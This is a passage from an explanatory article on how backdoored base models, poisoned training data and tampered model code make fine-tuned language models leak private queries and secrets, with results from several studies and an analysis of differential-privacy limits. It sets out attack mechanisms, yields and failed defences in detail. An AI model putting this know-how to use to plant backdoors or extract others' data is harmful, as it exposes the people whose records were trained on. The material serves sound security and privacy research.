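$$L = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \; - \; \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x*<sub><*i*</sub> means the tokens of the query before position *i*, and likewise for *y*. The second sum teaches the model to answer. The first teaches it to predict what users write, which a chatbot never has to do, and it rewards the model for memorising the queries word for word. Zhang and colleagues found that several open-source training tools included the first sum by default, among them version 0.15.1 of TRL, a widely used library from the AI company Hugging Face.

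Memorising the queries doesn't by itself make them easy to extract. A chat model processes a conversation as one text, with markers that show where the user's and assistant's turns begin. It learns queries as text that follows the user's marker, but someone typing into a chat window only receives text that follows the assistant's marker, where the model normally writes answers.

The planted instruction makes the model write, in the assistant's turn, the kind of text it would predict in the user's turn. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues compared the word that followed "Please" in the model's replies to the secret instruction with the word it predicted there in the user's turn. They could read these predictions because they had the model itself. Both models in the table had gone through the same private fine-tuning, but only one had the backdoor.

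| Next word after "Please" | Clean model's replies | Learned from training queries | Backdoored model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| give | 42% | 30% | 32% |
| provide | 6% | 16% | 17% |
| summarize | 6% | 14% | 9% |
| tell | 12% | 6% or less | 7% or less |

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence sums up such a comparison in one number. For two distributions *P* and *Q* over the next word *w*, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \ln \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

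This measure is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The backdoor reduced it from 0.61 to 0.11. If *P* is the distribution learned from the queries and *Q* the one in the replies, 0.61 means that the clean model typically gave the right next word a probability 1.8 times too low (*e*<sup>0.61</sup> ≈ 1.8). At 0.11, the factor is only 1.1. When asked for a training query, the backdoored model therefore started in nearly the right way, while the clean model's start was largely a guess at what a request might look like. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern with other opening words. The measurement covers only one word, so it supports their explanation but doesn't show that the rest of the query would be correct.

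It also helps to explain why fine-tuning doesn't break the backdoor. The company's data contains nothing like the secret instruction, so training on it does little to change the planted connection. But fine-tuning does change what the model predicts in the user's turn, so the secret instruction now makes it produce the company's queries.

### How many queries came back

Zhang and colleagues tested two Llama base models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen base models, with 7 and 32 billion. As private data they used 5,000 examples from a public dataset of either general instructions or finance, and fine-tuning made five passes over them. None of the general queries and 0.28% of the finance queries appeared in the data the publisher had used to plant the backdoor, so the models could hardly have learned the private queries before fine-tuning.

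The secret instruction asks for queries that begin with a chosen word. In the practical setting, the attacker guesses likely words from public datasets. This works because people start their requests in similar ways. The 50 most common opening words covered 88.5% of the general queries and 96.4% of the finance queries. In the ideal setting, the attacker knows every opening word in the private data and how many queries begin with it.

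| Test | Clean base model | Backdoored base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, general data, 15,000 replies | 5.0% (250 queries) | 39.6% (1,980 queries) |
| Best result in the practical setting | Lower, but plotted without a figure | 76.3% (3,815 queries) |
| Qwen 32B, ideal setting | Lower, but plotted without a figure | 94.9% (4,745 queries) |

These percentages count only queries that the model reproduced word for word. In another comparison in the paper, the clean 7-billion-parameter model reproduced 9.1%, or 455 queries, so the backdoor increased the yield about four- to eightfold. Zhang and colleagues conclude that simply asking a clean model for its training data isn't feasible. But a company whose clean model revealed 250 customers' messages to anyone who asked would still have a serious problem, even if the base model's publisher had done nothing wrong.

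The higher figures required many replies. In the practical setting, the attacker could collect as many as 100,000 to 600,000, depending on how many opening words they tried. The ideal result took about a million, or 200 for every query in the dataset. An operator who checked the logs could notice that much traffic built around one odd instruction. But a limit on traffic would have to be strict to prevent serious leaks, since the attacker needed fewer than eight replies for each of the 1,980 queries recovered from the 7-billion-parameter model.

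Zhang and colleagues also scored how close each reply came to a real query. If *p* is the opening stretch that a reply *r* shares exactly with the closest training query *x*, the match ratio is

$$\text{match ratio} = \frac{2 \times |p|}{|x| + |r|}$$

where the bars mean length in tokens. Take the query "Please list three uses for copper wire" and the reply "Please list three uses for old newspapers", and count words instead of tokens. Both have seven words and share the first five, so the ratio is 10/14, or 71%. If only the first word differed, the ratio would be zero, so this measure can miss replies that reveal most of a query. The table gives the average over ten replies for each opening word.

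| Model | General data, clean | General data, backdoored | Finance, clean | Finance, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 11.6% | 25.3% | 8.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 13.4% | 29.8% | 18.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 14.4% | 43.3% | 19.5% | 37.6% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 18.7% | 49.2% | 23.7% | 47.6% |

Within each family, the larger model leaked more, which fits the finding that larger models memorise more. But even the model that leaked most had an average match ratio below 50%, so many of the replies an attacker receives are partly or wholly invented. Most errors came near the beginning of a reply, where the model has little text to guide it. The clean models made more basic errors, such as starting with the wrong word, answering a question instead of repeating one, or replying that no such query existed.

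Zhang and colleagues also report a test on mathematics problems, but the printed results for both models are identical to the finance results in every digit, presumably by mistake. Their experiment with differential privacy gives better evidence that the attack works on mathematics, since the average match ratio was 50.9% before they added any protection.

These results do not show that the attack would recover a password or an account number. In *Secret Stealing Attacks*, Li and colleagues argue that backdoors planted in weights do not work well on rare random strings, which is why they hid theirs in the code that comes with a model. General instructions and finance questions are mostly ordinary English, so the model has to store less to reproduce them.

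The company would have little reason to suspect a backdoor. The backdoored base models scored within about one percentage point of models the researchers trained without the backdoor on a standard test of general knowledge, and did slightly better than them on a test of following instructions.

### Probing, longer training and differential privacy

A company that is suspicious of a model could ask it for its training data and check whether it reproduces that data unusually well. The company doesn't know the secret instruction, but a similar request might work, since models often respond to approximate triggers. Unlike an outsider, the company can also compare the replies with its own data.

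Zhang and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They planted one backdoor with a plain English instruction and another with a meaningless phrase.

| Planted instruction | Request used in the test | Queries recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Similar wording | 4.6% (230) |
| Plain English | The planted instruction | 39.6% (1,980) |
| Plain English | Similar wording | 26.7% (1,335) |
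| Meaningless phrase | The planted phrase | 35.9% (1,795) |
| Meaningless phrase | Similar wording | 6.2% (310) |

Probing easily exposes the plain-English backdoor. With the meaningless phrase, the model looks almost clean, at 6.2% against 4.6% for a clean model, and the attacker loses fewer than 200 queries by using it. A company that finds nothing by probing therefore can't rule out a backdoor triggered by a meaningless phrase.

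The leak generally worsened as fine-tuning continued, with the match ratio levelling off after seven or eight passes through the data. Each pass gives the model another chance to memorise the queries without contradicting the planted instruction. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, enough clean fine-tuning nearly erased a backdoor, but that backdoor's response was fixed in advance, whereas here the attacker wants the clean data itself.

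Safety training didn't help either. Zhang and colleagues added 1,000 examples of refused harmful requests to the general data, which cut the Qwen model's compliance with harmful requests from 82% to 32%, but its average match ratio rose from 29.8% to 33.9%. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the ratio fell only from 43.3% to 39.8%. Fine-tuning a small set of extra weights instead of the whole model made little difference, as did storing the finished weights at lower precision.

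Differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can change what the model reveals, did stop the leak. Zhang and colleagues applied it while fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 mathematics problems, then tested the model on 500 others. Smaller values of the privacy parameter *ε* give stronger protection.

| Protection | Test problems solved | Average match ratio |
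|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% (70) | 50.9% |
| *ε* = 100 | 4.6% (23) | 1.3% |
| *ε* = 50 | 3.6% (18) | 1.2% |
| *ε* = 16 | 1.8% (9) | 1.1% |
| *ε* = 8 | 2.2% (11) | 1.0% |
| *ε* = 4 | 1.2% (6) | 0.9% |

With differential privacy, the model lost between two thirds and nine tenths of its accuracy, and training took about one and a half times as much memory and time. Zhang and colleagues reasonably call this impractical, but the results are limited evidence about differential privacy in general. Even the loosest privacy setting almost eliminated the leak, and making it 25 times stricter changed little, which suggests that the model was hardly learning from the data at any of these settings. Zhang and colleagues took the settings from earlier work and tested a single small dataset, so better tuning or more data might make the method more practical.

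A weak formal guarantee isn't safe when a company doesn't trust the base model's publisher, even though the very loose setting of *ε* = 100 stopped this attack. Developers often accept a weak guarantee because real attacks usually reveal much less than it would allow. But Feng and Tramèr showed that a tampered base model can bring the actual leak close to that limit.

Other standard remedies need something the company lacks. Published methods for blending the suspect weights with those of a clean model require the publisher's original training data or a clean model trained on it. Methods that make a model unlearn a backdoor usually require the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest filters that block training data in a model's output as future work. The company is well placed to build one because it has the complete list of queries, but a filter that looked for exact copies would miss a query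 with one word changed.

### Leaving the queries out of the loss

In the ICLR version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues (2026) again conclude that no defence they examined was satisfactory. But an appendix contains a much more encouraging result, which they present as evidence of how the attack works. They fine-tuned the backdoored 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the general data again, this time computing the loss only on the replies.

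| Loss computed on | Average match ratio | Best of ten replies |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and replies | 29.8% | 63.5% |
| Replies only | 5.2% | 14.3% |

Leaving the queries out of the loss reduced the leak to below that of a clean base model fine-tuned in the usual way, which scored 13.4% on average. This suggests that most of the successes in the main results came from fine-tuning. The base models might have memorised some of the "private" data during pre-training, since it was public, and short queries are easy to guess. But if either explained most of the successes, leaving the queries out of the loss would have made little difference.

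The test covers one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many queries were still recovered in full. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the same measure against an attack that poisons the fine-tuning data, using a Qwen and a Llama model and two mathematics datasets. Near-verbatim extraction fell in all four combinations of model and dataset, but poisoning remained a risk.

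Some risk remains, probably for two reasons. Removing the first sum from the equation for *L* leaves *x* in the second, so the query still affects how training changes the weights, as *Unmasking the Secret Code* points out. Replies also often repeat parts of the query. If a customer gives an order number and the assistant repeats it to confirm, the model learns to predict the number as part of the reply.

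Many developers now get this protection by default, but it can depend on how they store their data. By version 0.20.0, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* described a default that computes the loss only on the reply when the dataset keeps prompts and replies in separate fields. *SFT Trainer*, Hugging Face's guide to version 1.12.0, describes the same default for that format. If conversations are stored as a list of messages, however, the software computes the loss on everything, including the user's messages, unless the developer turns on a setting that restricts it to the assistant's messages. This is a natural way to store chat logs, so the companies with the most sensitive queries may be the ones that have to change the setting.

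That setting also requires a conversation template that marks where the assistant's text begins and ends. TRL adds the marks automatically for some well-known model families, but developers using other models have to check that their template includes them. By contrast, LLaMA-Factory's *Arguments*, the list of settings for another popular fine-tuning tool, shows that the tool leaves prompts out of the loss by default.

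Changing the loss protects only data that the company uses for training. Many companies instead keep private documents in a searchable collection and add the relevant passages to the prompt with each question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes a backdoor that a publisher plants in the model that writes the answers. The model doesn't need to memorise the documents, because they are already in the prompt, and it hides the leaked text in a reversible code. The backdoor kept working after clean fine-tuning and under the detection methods that the study tried, though the study didn't test methods designed specifically to remove backdoors.

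## Poison that makes a model reveal someone else's secret

An attacker who can only add text to a training set has far less power than the publisher of a base model, but can still make a model trained on that set memorise a record that someone else contributed and the attacker has never seen. The attacker usually knows what kind of record to expect, such as a form with a space for a social security number, and later has the trained model fill in the space.

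The attacker can't plant the response, because the response is the secret they don't know. The attack can also partly succeed. Even if the model never writes out a secret six-digit number, it may help the attacker narrow a million possibilities down to a few hundred, which is enough if the attacker can check guesses. Researchers therefore needed a way to measure partial leaks.

### Canaries and exposure

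Carlini and colleagues introduced such a measure in *The Secret Sharer*. A developer takes a sentence with a blank, such as "The random number is ...", fills the blank with a random value and adds this sentence, the canary, to the training data. After training, the developer calculates how probable the model finds the sentence with each possible value in the blank, and ranks the values from most to least probable. If there are *N* possible values and the true one has rank *r*, its exposure in bits is

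$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2 r$$

For a six-digit number there are a million candidates, and log₂ 1,000,000 is about 19.9.

| Rank of the true number | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 bits |
| 10 | 16.6 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits |
| 500,000 | 1.0 bit |
| 1,000,000 | 0 bits |

If the model has learned nothing about the canary, the rank is random and the exposure is below 1 bit half the time. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates (29.9 bits for a nine-digit number), so 15 bits of exposure means different things for different kinds of secret.

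An ordinary user may never see a secret that has high exposure. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, the canary 281265017 ranked first among a billion candidates, yet the model's most likely first digit was 0. Letting the model continue the sentence would therefore have produced a different number, but a systematic search of its predictions found the right one.

The other numbers near the top of that ranking were all slight variations on the canary. The second-ranked number differed from it by one digit and was about 15 times less probable. So training a model on a secret also makes similar values more probable.

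Language models can leak secrets without any poison. Carlini and colleagues trained small models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. They then tried to extract ten real social security and credit card numbers that the employees had sent, and recovered three.

### The first evidence that poison increases leaks

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to show that an attacker can make a model leak more about individual records just by adding training data. In earlier attacks with this aim, the attacker also controlled the training code or the model's design, or took an active part in training.

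An attacker can learn a secret from a model only if the secret affects how the model behaves, so the poison has to increase that effect. It does this by training the model to predict something else in the secret's place. The true record then produces a larger prediction error during training and changes the model more. Unusual records were already known to leak the most, and the poison in effect makes an ordinary record unusual.

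The clearest evidence for this explanation comes from image classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues used membership inference to test whether particular photographs were in the training data, allowing false alarms on only 0.1% of the photographs that were not. Eight poisoned examples per photograph raised the detection rate from 7% to 59%. For the photographs that were hardest to detect without poisoning, the rate rose from 0.1% to 43%, while the rate for the easiest hardly changed. If an attacker can add training data, people can't rely on having a typical record to protect them.

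To test language models, Tramèr and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 on about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each canary was a random six-digit number placed after a 125-token passage. They averaged the results over 2,025 combinations of passage and number. The last column of the table shows the average exposure converted to a rank.

| What the attacker could do | Average exposure | Equivalent rank among a million |
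|---|---|---|
| Query the model | 3.1 bits | 117,000 |
| Query it and add poison | 7.3 bits | 6,300 |
| Query it and compare it with clean models | 7.4 bits | 5,900 |
| Compare and add poison | 9.2 bits | 1,700 |
| Compare, add poison and choose the text before the secret | 11.4 bits | 370 |

The comparison with clean models matters because every language model assigns some numbers a higher probability than others. A number like 123456 ranks near the top even if it was never a secret. An attacker who trains a few models on similar text can look instead for numbers that are unusually probable only under the target model. Poison alone helped about as much as this comparison, so it could replace the comparison when the target is too large for an attacker to imitate.

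In the strongest attack, the poison made up about 0.3% of the data. The attacker found half of the secrets within 230 guesses, compared with 9,018 without poison. Poison raised the share found within 100 guesses from 10% to 42%. An attacker might be able to choose the text before the secret, for example by supplying a template that users fill in. An attacker who can't choose that text must know at least its last eight tokens, or about six words, for the poison to help.

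At 11.4 bits, the attack narrows down the secret but doesn't fully reveal it, because about 8.5 of its 19.9 bits remain unknown. The attacker also needs the model's loss on text of their choice, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show, and a way to check several hundred guesses.

### Teaching a model to memorise

Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Teach LLMs to Phish*, went further and made models write out the complete secret. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Enron emails, to which they had added a random 12-digit number to stand in for a credit card number. In most experiments the number appeared twice. They counted a success only if the model produced all 12 digits, and trained at least 100 models for each measurement. Models trained without poison never produced the number.

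The poison was a few dozen to a hundred ordinary-looking sentences containing other invented numbers. It never contained the secret. How well the attack worked depended on what the attacker knew about the text before the secret.

| What the attacker knew when adding the poison | Secrets recovered in full |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10–15% |
| That the secret would follow a person's biography | About 40% |
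| The exact text before the secret | About two thirds |

Even 10% is far better than chance, since a blind guess would get the number right once in a trillion attempts. In many of the failures, the model gave the first six to nine digits correctly and then repeated them.

Panda and colleagues think the poison teaches the model a general habit of memorising numbers in this kind of text. In support of this, extraction succeeded more often when they changed the name, job and other details in the final prompt, so the model had not simply tied the number to one exact passage. The success rate reached 80% in the best cases.

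Panda and colleagues used poison containing the exact text that precedes the secret when they tested model size, length of pre-training, repetition and how long the poison's effect lasts. They call it a very strong assumption that an attacker would know this text, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to what a typical attacker could expect. Larger models and models with more pre-training leaked more. A second copy of the secret raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points. The relative gain was larger for a 21-digit number, which the attack recovered at most 1% of the time from one copy and almost 20% of the time from two.

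The model's tendency to memorise secrets lasted much longer than its memory of any one secret. When Panda and colleagues added the poison a third of the way through pre-training, then trained the model on clean text for 10,000 steps before it saw the secret, the attack still succeeded about 30% of the time. When they added the poison at the end of pre-training, it succeeded almost 10% of the time. But once the model had seen the secret, 1,000 further steps of clean training (64,000 examples, at 64 per step) reduced the success rate to zero. In a test with ten secrets, where the attacker again knew the text before each one almost exactly, the attack recovered at least one secret in over 20% of runs after 4,000 steps, but none after 10,000.

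In most of the experiments, the attacker could query the model during training, right after it was trained on the secret. A real attacker usually has to wait for the finished model. The high success rates therefore apply to secrets that appear near the end of fine-tuning, or in datasets small enough that training finishes soon afterwards.

Removing duplicate passages would not stop the attack, because the poisoned sentences can all be different. Panda and colleagues suggest that owners could add dummy numbers to their own data so that an attacker would extract those instead, but they didn't test this.

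### An isolated minimum around the secret

Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, report the highest success rates so far. The name comes from a common way of picturing training as a landscape. Each possible value of the secret is a place, and the model's loss on that value is the height of the ground there. Values that differ by only a digit or two are neighbours.

Ordinary training on a secret number lowers the model's loss on that number but also on similar ones, as in Carlini and colleagues' ranking, so the model spreads its probability over many of them. The poison raises the loss on all these numbers. The attacker can do this without knowing the secret, because a random decoy drawn from a billion possible numbers will almost never be the true one. Only the true record in the training data lowers the loss again, and only for the true number. To fit that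 record, the model has to store the exact digits instead of learning roughly what such numbers look like, which leaves the loss low on the true number and high on those around it.

A moderate change in the model's scores at each digit can make it much more likely to write a whole number correctly. Suppose that at each digit of a nine-digit number, the model scores the correct digit 2 points above the other nine, and that probability is proportional to *e* raised to the score. Each correct digit then has a probability of 45%, and the whole number has a probability of 0.45⁹, or about 0.08%. If the poison lowers the scores of the wrong digits by 3 points, these probabilities rise to 94% and 59%.

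Al Mamun and colleagues tested nine language models, ranging from 82 million to 13 billion parameters, each with 100 secrets in its training data. The attacker controls how training computes the loss in one version of the attack and only contributes data in the other. The table shows the share of secrets to which the model assigned a probability above 10% or 50%, given the preceding text.

| Models | Clean, above 10% | Poisoned data alone, above 10% | Poisoned data alone, above 50% | Control of training, above 50% |
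|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six small models, 82–355 million parameters | 2–15% | 92–100% | 54–76% | 99–100% |
| Three Llama models, 1–13 billion parameters | 0% | 100% | 98–100% | 99–100% |

If each reply has a 10% chance of revealing the secret, an attacker has a 65% chance of seeing it at least once in ten replies. Al Mamun and colleagues give an overall success rate of 86% for poisoned data alone. This matches the average over the nine models at a threshold of 30%, which is between the two thresholds in the table. At the 50% threshold, the average is 75%, because the small models did worse.

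The poisoned models' average scores on six standard tests of ability stayed within about two percentage points of the clean models', so an owner would be unlikely to notice the poisoning. The attack also worked on models that read images of medical forms.

The attack also worked in federated learning. With one dishonest participant out of ten, the shared model assigned a probability above 50% to between 83% and 100% of the others' secrets. Al Mamun and colleagues tested four published defences in this setting, using a small GPT-2 model. M-Krum and FreqFed, which try to limit the effect of bad updates, failed. Mesas, which looks for suspicious updates, removed the dishonest participant but also several honest ones. AlignIns, which checks whether each update points in an unusual direction, removed only the dishonest participant and stopped the attack.

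### From twenty passes to one

Al Mamun and colleagues trained every model in the table for 20 epochs, or complete passes over the data, so each secret had at least 20 chances to change the weights. The clean models had already memorised a good deal. In one test, a clean 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model gave a particular nine-digit number a probability of 0.3%, about three million times better than chance. Poison alone raised this to 44%. The experiment shows that poison can greatly strengthen memorisation that is already under way, but it provides little evidence about secrets that a model sees only once.

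Repeated passes are realistic when a company fine-tunes a model on a small private dataset, and the experiments on tampered base models used five. In pre-training, developers usually show a model most of its text about once, and leaks there appear to be much weaker. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's model for suggesting how to finish sentences in emails, by adding canaries to more than a billion training sequences. A canary that appeared once left no measurable trace, and one that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10 bits, too low for their extraction method to recover it. However, Smart Compose was an older kind of network with only millions of parameters, and nobody had poisoned its data.

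Panda and colleagues come closer to the case of interest, because their secrets appeared only once or twice, in models with billions of parameters. Poison can clearly work without many repetitions of the secret. But their models forgot secrets quickly, which is a serious obstacle in a long training run. Models in the *Hubble* experiments also forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of pre-training.

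Larger models may be more vulnerable to this attack. On Pythia, the attack worked better on models with more parameters, and the Llama models leaked more than the small models when the attacker could only add data. The Llama comparison is weak evidence, though, because those models had different training data and only a small set of extra weights was trained. The Llama model with 1 billion parameters also leaked as much as the one with 13 billion.

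The attack also needs a lot of poison. In the test with medical forms, the attacker who could only add data contributed about 10,000 poisoned examples to a dataset of 200,000, or roughly 5%, and needed a model of the same design as the target to prepare them. A contributor to a fine-tuning dataset might manage both, but 5% of a pre-training corpus is out of reach. Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of examples could make models produce gibberish even when the corpus was larger, but it is not known whether the same holds for revealing secrets. None of these three studies tested a secret that a large model saw once, early in a full pre-training run, so the threat to fine-tuning is much better established than the threat to pre-training.

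### What differential privacy guarantees

If poison works by increasing one record's influence, an obvious defence is to limit how much influence any record can have. Tramèr and colleagues tried a simple version on image classifiers by capping each example's loss. A moderate cap weakened the poison's effect but left the models vulnerable to ordinary membership inference. A severe cap reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance, but it also lowered the models' accuracy from 91% to 87%, and poison could still triple the inference attack's success rate.

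Differential privacy turns the same idea into a guarantee. The usual method for neural networks, called DP-SGD, caps how far each example can push the weights in a training step and then adds random noise to the combined push. The guarantee compares two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one record. For training method *M* and any set of outcomes *E*,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

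A smaller *ε* means stronger protection, and *δ* is a small allowance for rare failures. The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets, including pairs in which an attacker wrote all the other records.

A limit on stealing secrets follows directly. Suppose one record contains a secret that is equally likely to be any of *N* values, and let *E* be the event that the attacker's final guess is right. If the model trains without that record, nothing it does can depend on the secret, so the guess is right with probability 1/*N*. Adding the record back can multiply this by at most *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> and add at most *δ*:

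$$\Pr[\text{correct guess}] \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{N} + \delta$$

With a million possible values and an *ε* of 8, *e*⁸ is about 2,981, so the limit is about 0.3% plus *δ*. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) proves the version without *δ*. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general limit that includes this one. It assumes an attacker who knows every other record, and notes that this assumption covers attackers who poison the data.

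The same *ε* can protect one kind of secret well and another hardly at all. The table leaves out *δ*, and its last column uses a slightly tighter formula from Kulynych and colleagues for facts with two possible values.

| *ε* | One of a billion values | One of a million values | A yes-or-no fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.0003% | 73% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 0.3% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 2.2% | Over 99.99% |
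| 14 | 0.12% | No limit | Over 99.99% |

At an *ε* of 8, the guarantee strongly protects a social security number but does almost nothing to protect the fact that someone has a particular disease. The allowance *δ* also has to be tiny, because a *δ* of 1% would be larger than most of the limits in the first two columns.

Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly. If the secret appears in two records, the inequality applies twice and the limit becomes

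$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{N} + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

With an *ε* of 8, *e*¹⁶ is about 8.9 million, so the guarantee sets no limit for a secret with a million possible values. Developers can avoid this by protecting all the data about one person as a single unit, if they can find it all. Repeated passes over one record don't cause this problem, because the calculation of *ε* already includes every training step.

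These figures are upper limits, and real leaks are often far smaller. Carlini and colleagues trained small models with *ε* values from 0.65 to a billion. The canary's exposure never rose above 3.2 bits, compared with 31 without differential privacy, even though the formal guarantee was meaningless at the weakest settings. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) found that two methods with the same *ε* can differ in how well they resist data reconstruction. But Carlini and colleagues did not use poison, which can push an average record towards the worst case that these limits describe.

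### A signal that noise did not remove

Al Mamun and colleagues claim that their attack defeats differential privacy as developers commonly use it. They used DP-SGD to train a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, and the attacker also controlled the loss. At every noise level they tried, the defence stopped the secret from being the model's most likely answer. However, the loss around the secret still had an unusual shape, which an attacker who could query the loss on chosen text could use to rank a list of candidates.

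| *ε* | Loss on ordinary text | Position of the secret among the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | In the top 100 |
| 100 | 4.01 | In the top 100 |
| 500 | 3.76 | In the top 50 |
| Infinite, most noise | 3.20 | In the top 5 |
| Infinite, less noise | 1.90 | First |
| Infinite, least noise | 0.71 | First |

The secret came first only where *ε* was infinite, which means there was no privacy guarantee for the results to contradict. The results do show that a little noise may not be enough against poison, although it was enough to stop ordinary memorisation in Carlini and colleagues' models. But Al Mamun and colleagues tested no *ε* below 10, the range that Kulynych and colleagues describe as a common rule of thumb in deep learning.

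Their explanation is that differential privacy limits a record's influence on the weights but not on the shape of the loss. This is wrong whenever *ε* is finite, because the loss is computed from the weights and the guarantee covers everything that can be computed from them. The upper limit on correct guesses therefore applies equally to an attacker who studies the loss and one who reads the model's replies.

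The result at an *ε* of 10 does come with a privacy guarantee, which limits how likely the attack is to succeed. Someone with 100 blind guesses among *N* candidates succeeds with probability 100/*N*, so the guarantee limits the attack's probability of success to 100*e*¹⁰/*N* plus *δ*. If the candidates were all one billion nine-digit numbers, that would be about 0.2%, and reaching the top 100 would be very surprising. If there were a million candidates or fewer, the formula would set no limit and the result would be unremarkable. Al Mamun and colleagues state neither the number of candidates nor how many copies of the secret the data contained.

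One of the paper's results suggests that the list of candidates was short. At an *ε* of 10, the secret scored 0.67 standard deviations below the decoys' average. If the scores followed a bell curve, about three quarters of the decoys ranked above the secret, so it could be in the top 100 only if there were fewer than about 135 candidates. With a list that short, the reported success is close to what chance would give. But the paper also reports that the secret never reached the top 100 without poison, which is hard to explain if there were so few candidates.

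The result would be consistent with the theorem if the list of candidates was short, the training data contained several copies of the secret, *δ* was large or *ε* was miscalculated. It could also be luck, since the test followed a single number. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the test with many random secrets, each in one record, and a known set of candidates. They should also restrict the attacker to adding data, because the guarantee assumes that the training code works as designed, and an attacker who can rewrite the code could turn off the noise.

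Al Mamun and colleagues have stronger evidence that protection makes a model less useful. With almost no noise, the unpoisoned model's loss on ordinary text was 0.68, meaning it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 51%. At an *ε* of 10, the loss was 4.77 and the probability was under 1%. Differential privacy also destroyed most of the tampered base models' accuracy. Panda and colleagues didn't test differential privacy, because in 2024 they knew of no efficient way to fine-tune a model with billions of parameters under it without making the model far less useful.

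## How poison reaches a model through shared datasets, checkpoints and code

All of these attacks require someone to get poisoned text, altered weights or tampered code into another organisation's training run. Attackers have an easier time doing this because few organisations build a model from scratch. Most download datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) that strangers produced, along with the code that runs the checkpoints.

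### Secrets stolen by a model's own code

Some models work only if the user also runs code files supplied by the publisher. *Secret Stealing Attacks* reports that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, require this. It also cites a count of over 45,000 repositories with such files on five sharing platforms. None of the platforms runs the files in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the harm a program can do.

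The attacker in their experiments is in the position of a dishonest base-model publisher, with only black-box access to the finished chatbot, except that the publisher's code also runs during fine-tuning. The victim controls the training scripts and data, and trains on machines with no internet connection.

Li and colleagues argue that this extra access is necessary for stealing access keys and identity numbers, because ordinary memorisation is too unreliable for them. A key doesn't follow a predictable opening word, so the attacker has no natural prompt for it. Secrets are also rare, making up about 0.37% of the tokens in a collection of company emails, so nearly all of the training pushes the weights towards something else. And if the model produces a plausible key, the attacker can't tell whether it is real.

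The tampered code picks out strings that look like secrets and repeatedly trains the model to return each one when given a request the attacker can predict. It also attaches a short check value to each one, which an invented secret would be unlikely to match. The result resembles the memory backdoor but stores only the valuable parts of the data. When Li and colleagues switched off the repetition in a test on medical data, the share of secrets recovered fell from 99.75% to zero.

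The main results come from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

| Fine-tuning data | Secrets recovered exactly | Relative change in ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks | 98.4% | −1.0% |
| Medical questions | 100% | −2.4% |
| Company emails | 99.1% | −2.9% |

Three other models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, returned at least 98.8% of the secrets. The share returned fell when there were more secrets to store. When secrets made up 0.68% of the tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model returned 67% of them and an 8-billion-parameter model returned 85%.

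The researchers invented all of these secrets and inserted them into public data. In a separate test on real company emails, the code found about 99% of the sensitive strings, but 12–16% of what it picked out was not sensitive. That test did not measure whether a trained model would return the strings.

Li and colleagues also report that Zhang and colleagues' attack, which alters only the weights, recovered none of the secrets. This comparison may be unfair, because Li and colleagues counted a recovery only if the check value was also correct, and the older attack doesn't produce check values. If they applied this rule to both attacks, the older one could only score zero.

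### Which checks would have caught the tampered code

Li and colleagues tried several checks that a careful company might run.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Four scanners for dangerous code | No alerts |
| 30 code reviews by two AI models | Neither identified the backdoor |
| Safety filter on the model's replies | Missed 23% of secrets in plain text and 94% in encoded form |
| Filter for out-of-place words in prompts | 99.89% of secrets still recovered |
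| Automated search for the trigger | No working trigger found |
| Differential privacy, *ε* = 4 | No secrets recovered |

The loss in the training log also looked normal. Differential privacy was the only defence that fully worked, but it erased more than half of the model's improvement from fine-tuning. Li and colleagues add that the attacker's code could turn this protection off, since the code runs inside the training process.

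Training took 13.8% longer with the tampered code, but a company could notice this only if it had a clean run to compare. Li and colleagues suggest monitoring how much each layer changes during training, and they concede that tracing how the code handles the data might reveal the attack. They didn't test either measure, or stricter limits on what model code may do.

Li and colleagues' most direct advice is not to run a publisher's code by default. They also recommend removing credentials from the data before training, which should protect against any attack of this kind, because a model can't memorise a key that isn't in its training data. Cleaning is imperfect, however, and they cite a Canadian investigation published in 2026 that found sensitive information in conversations used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite filtering and human review.

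### Poisoned checkpoints and coding agents

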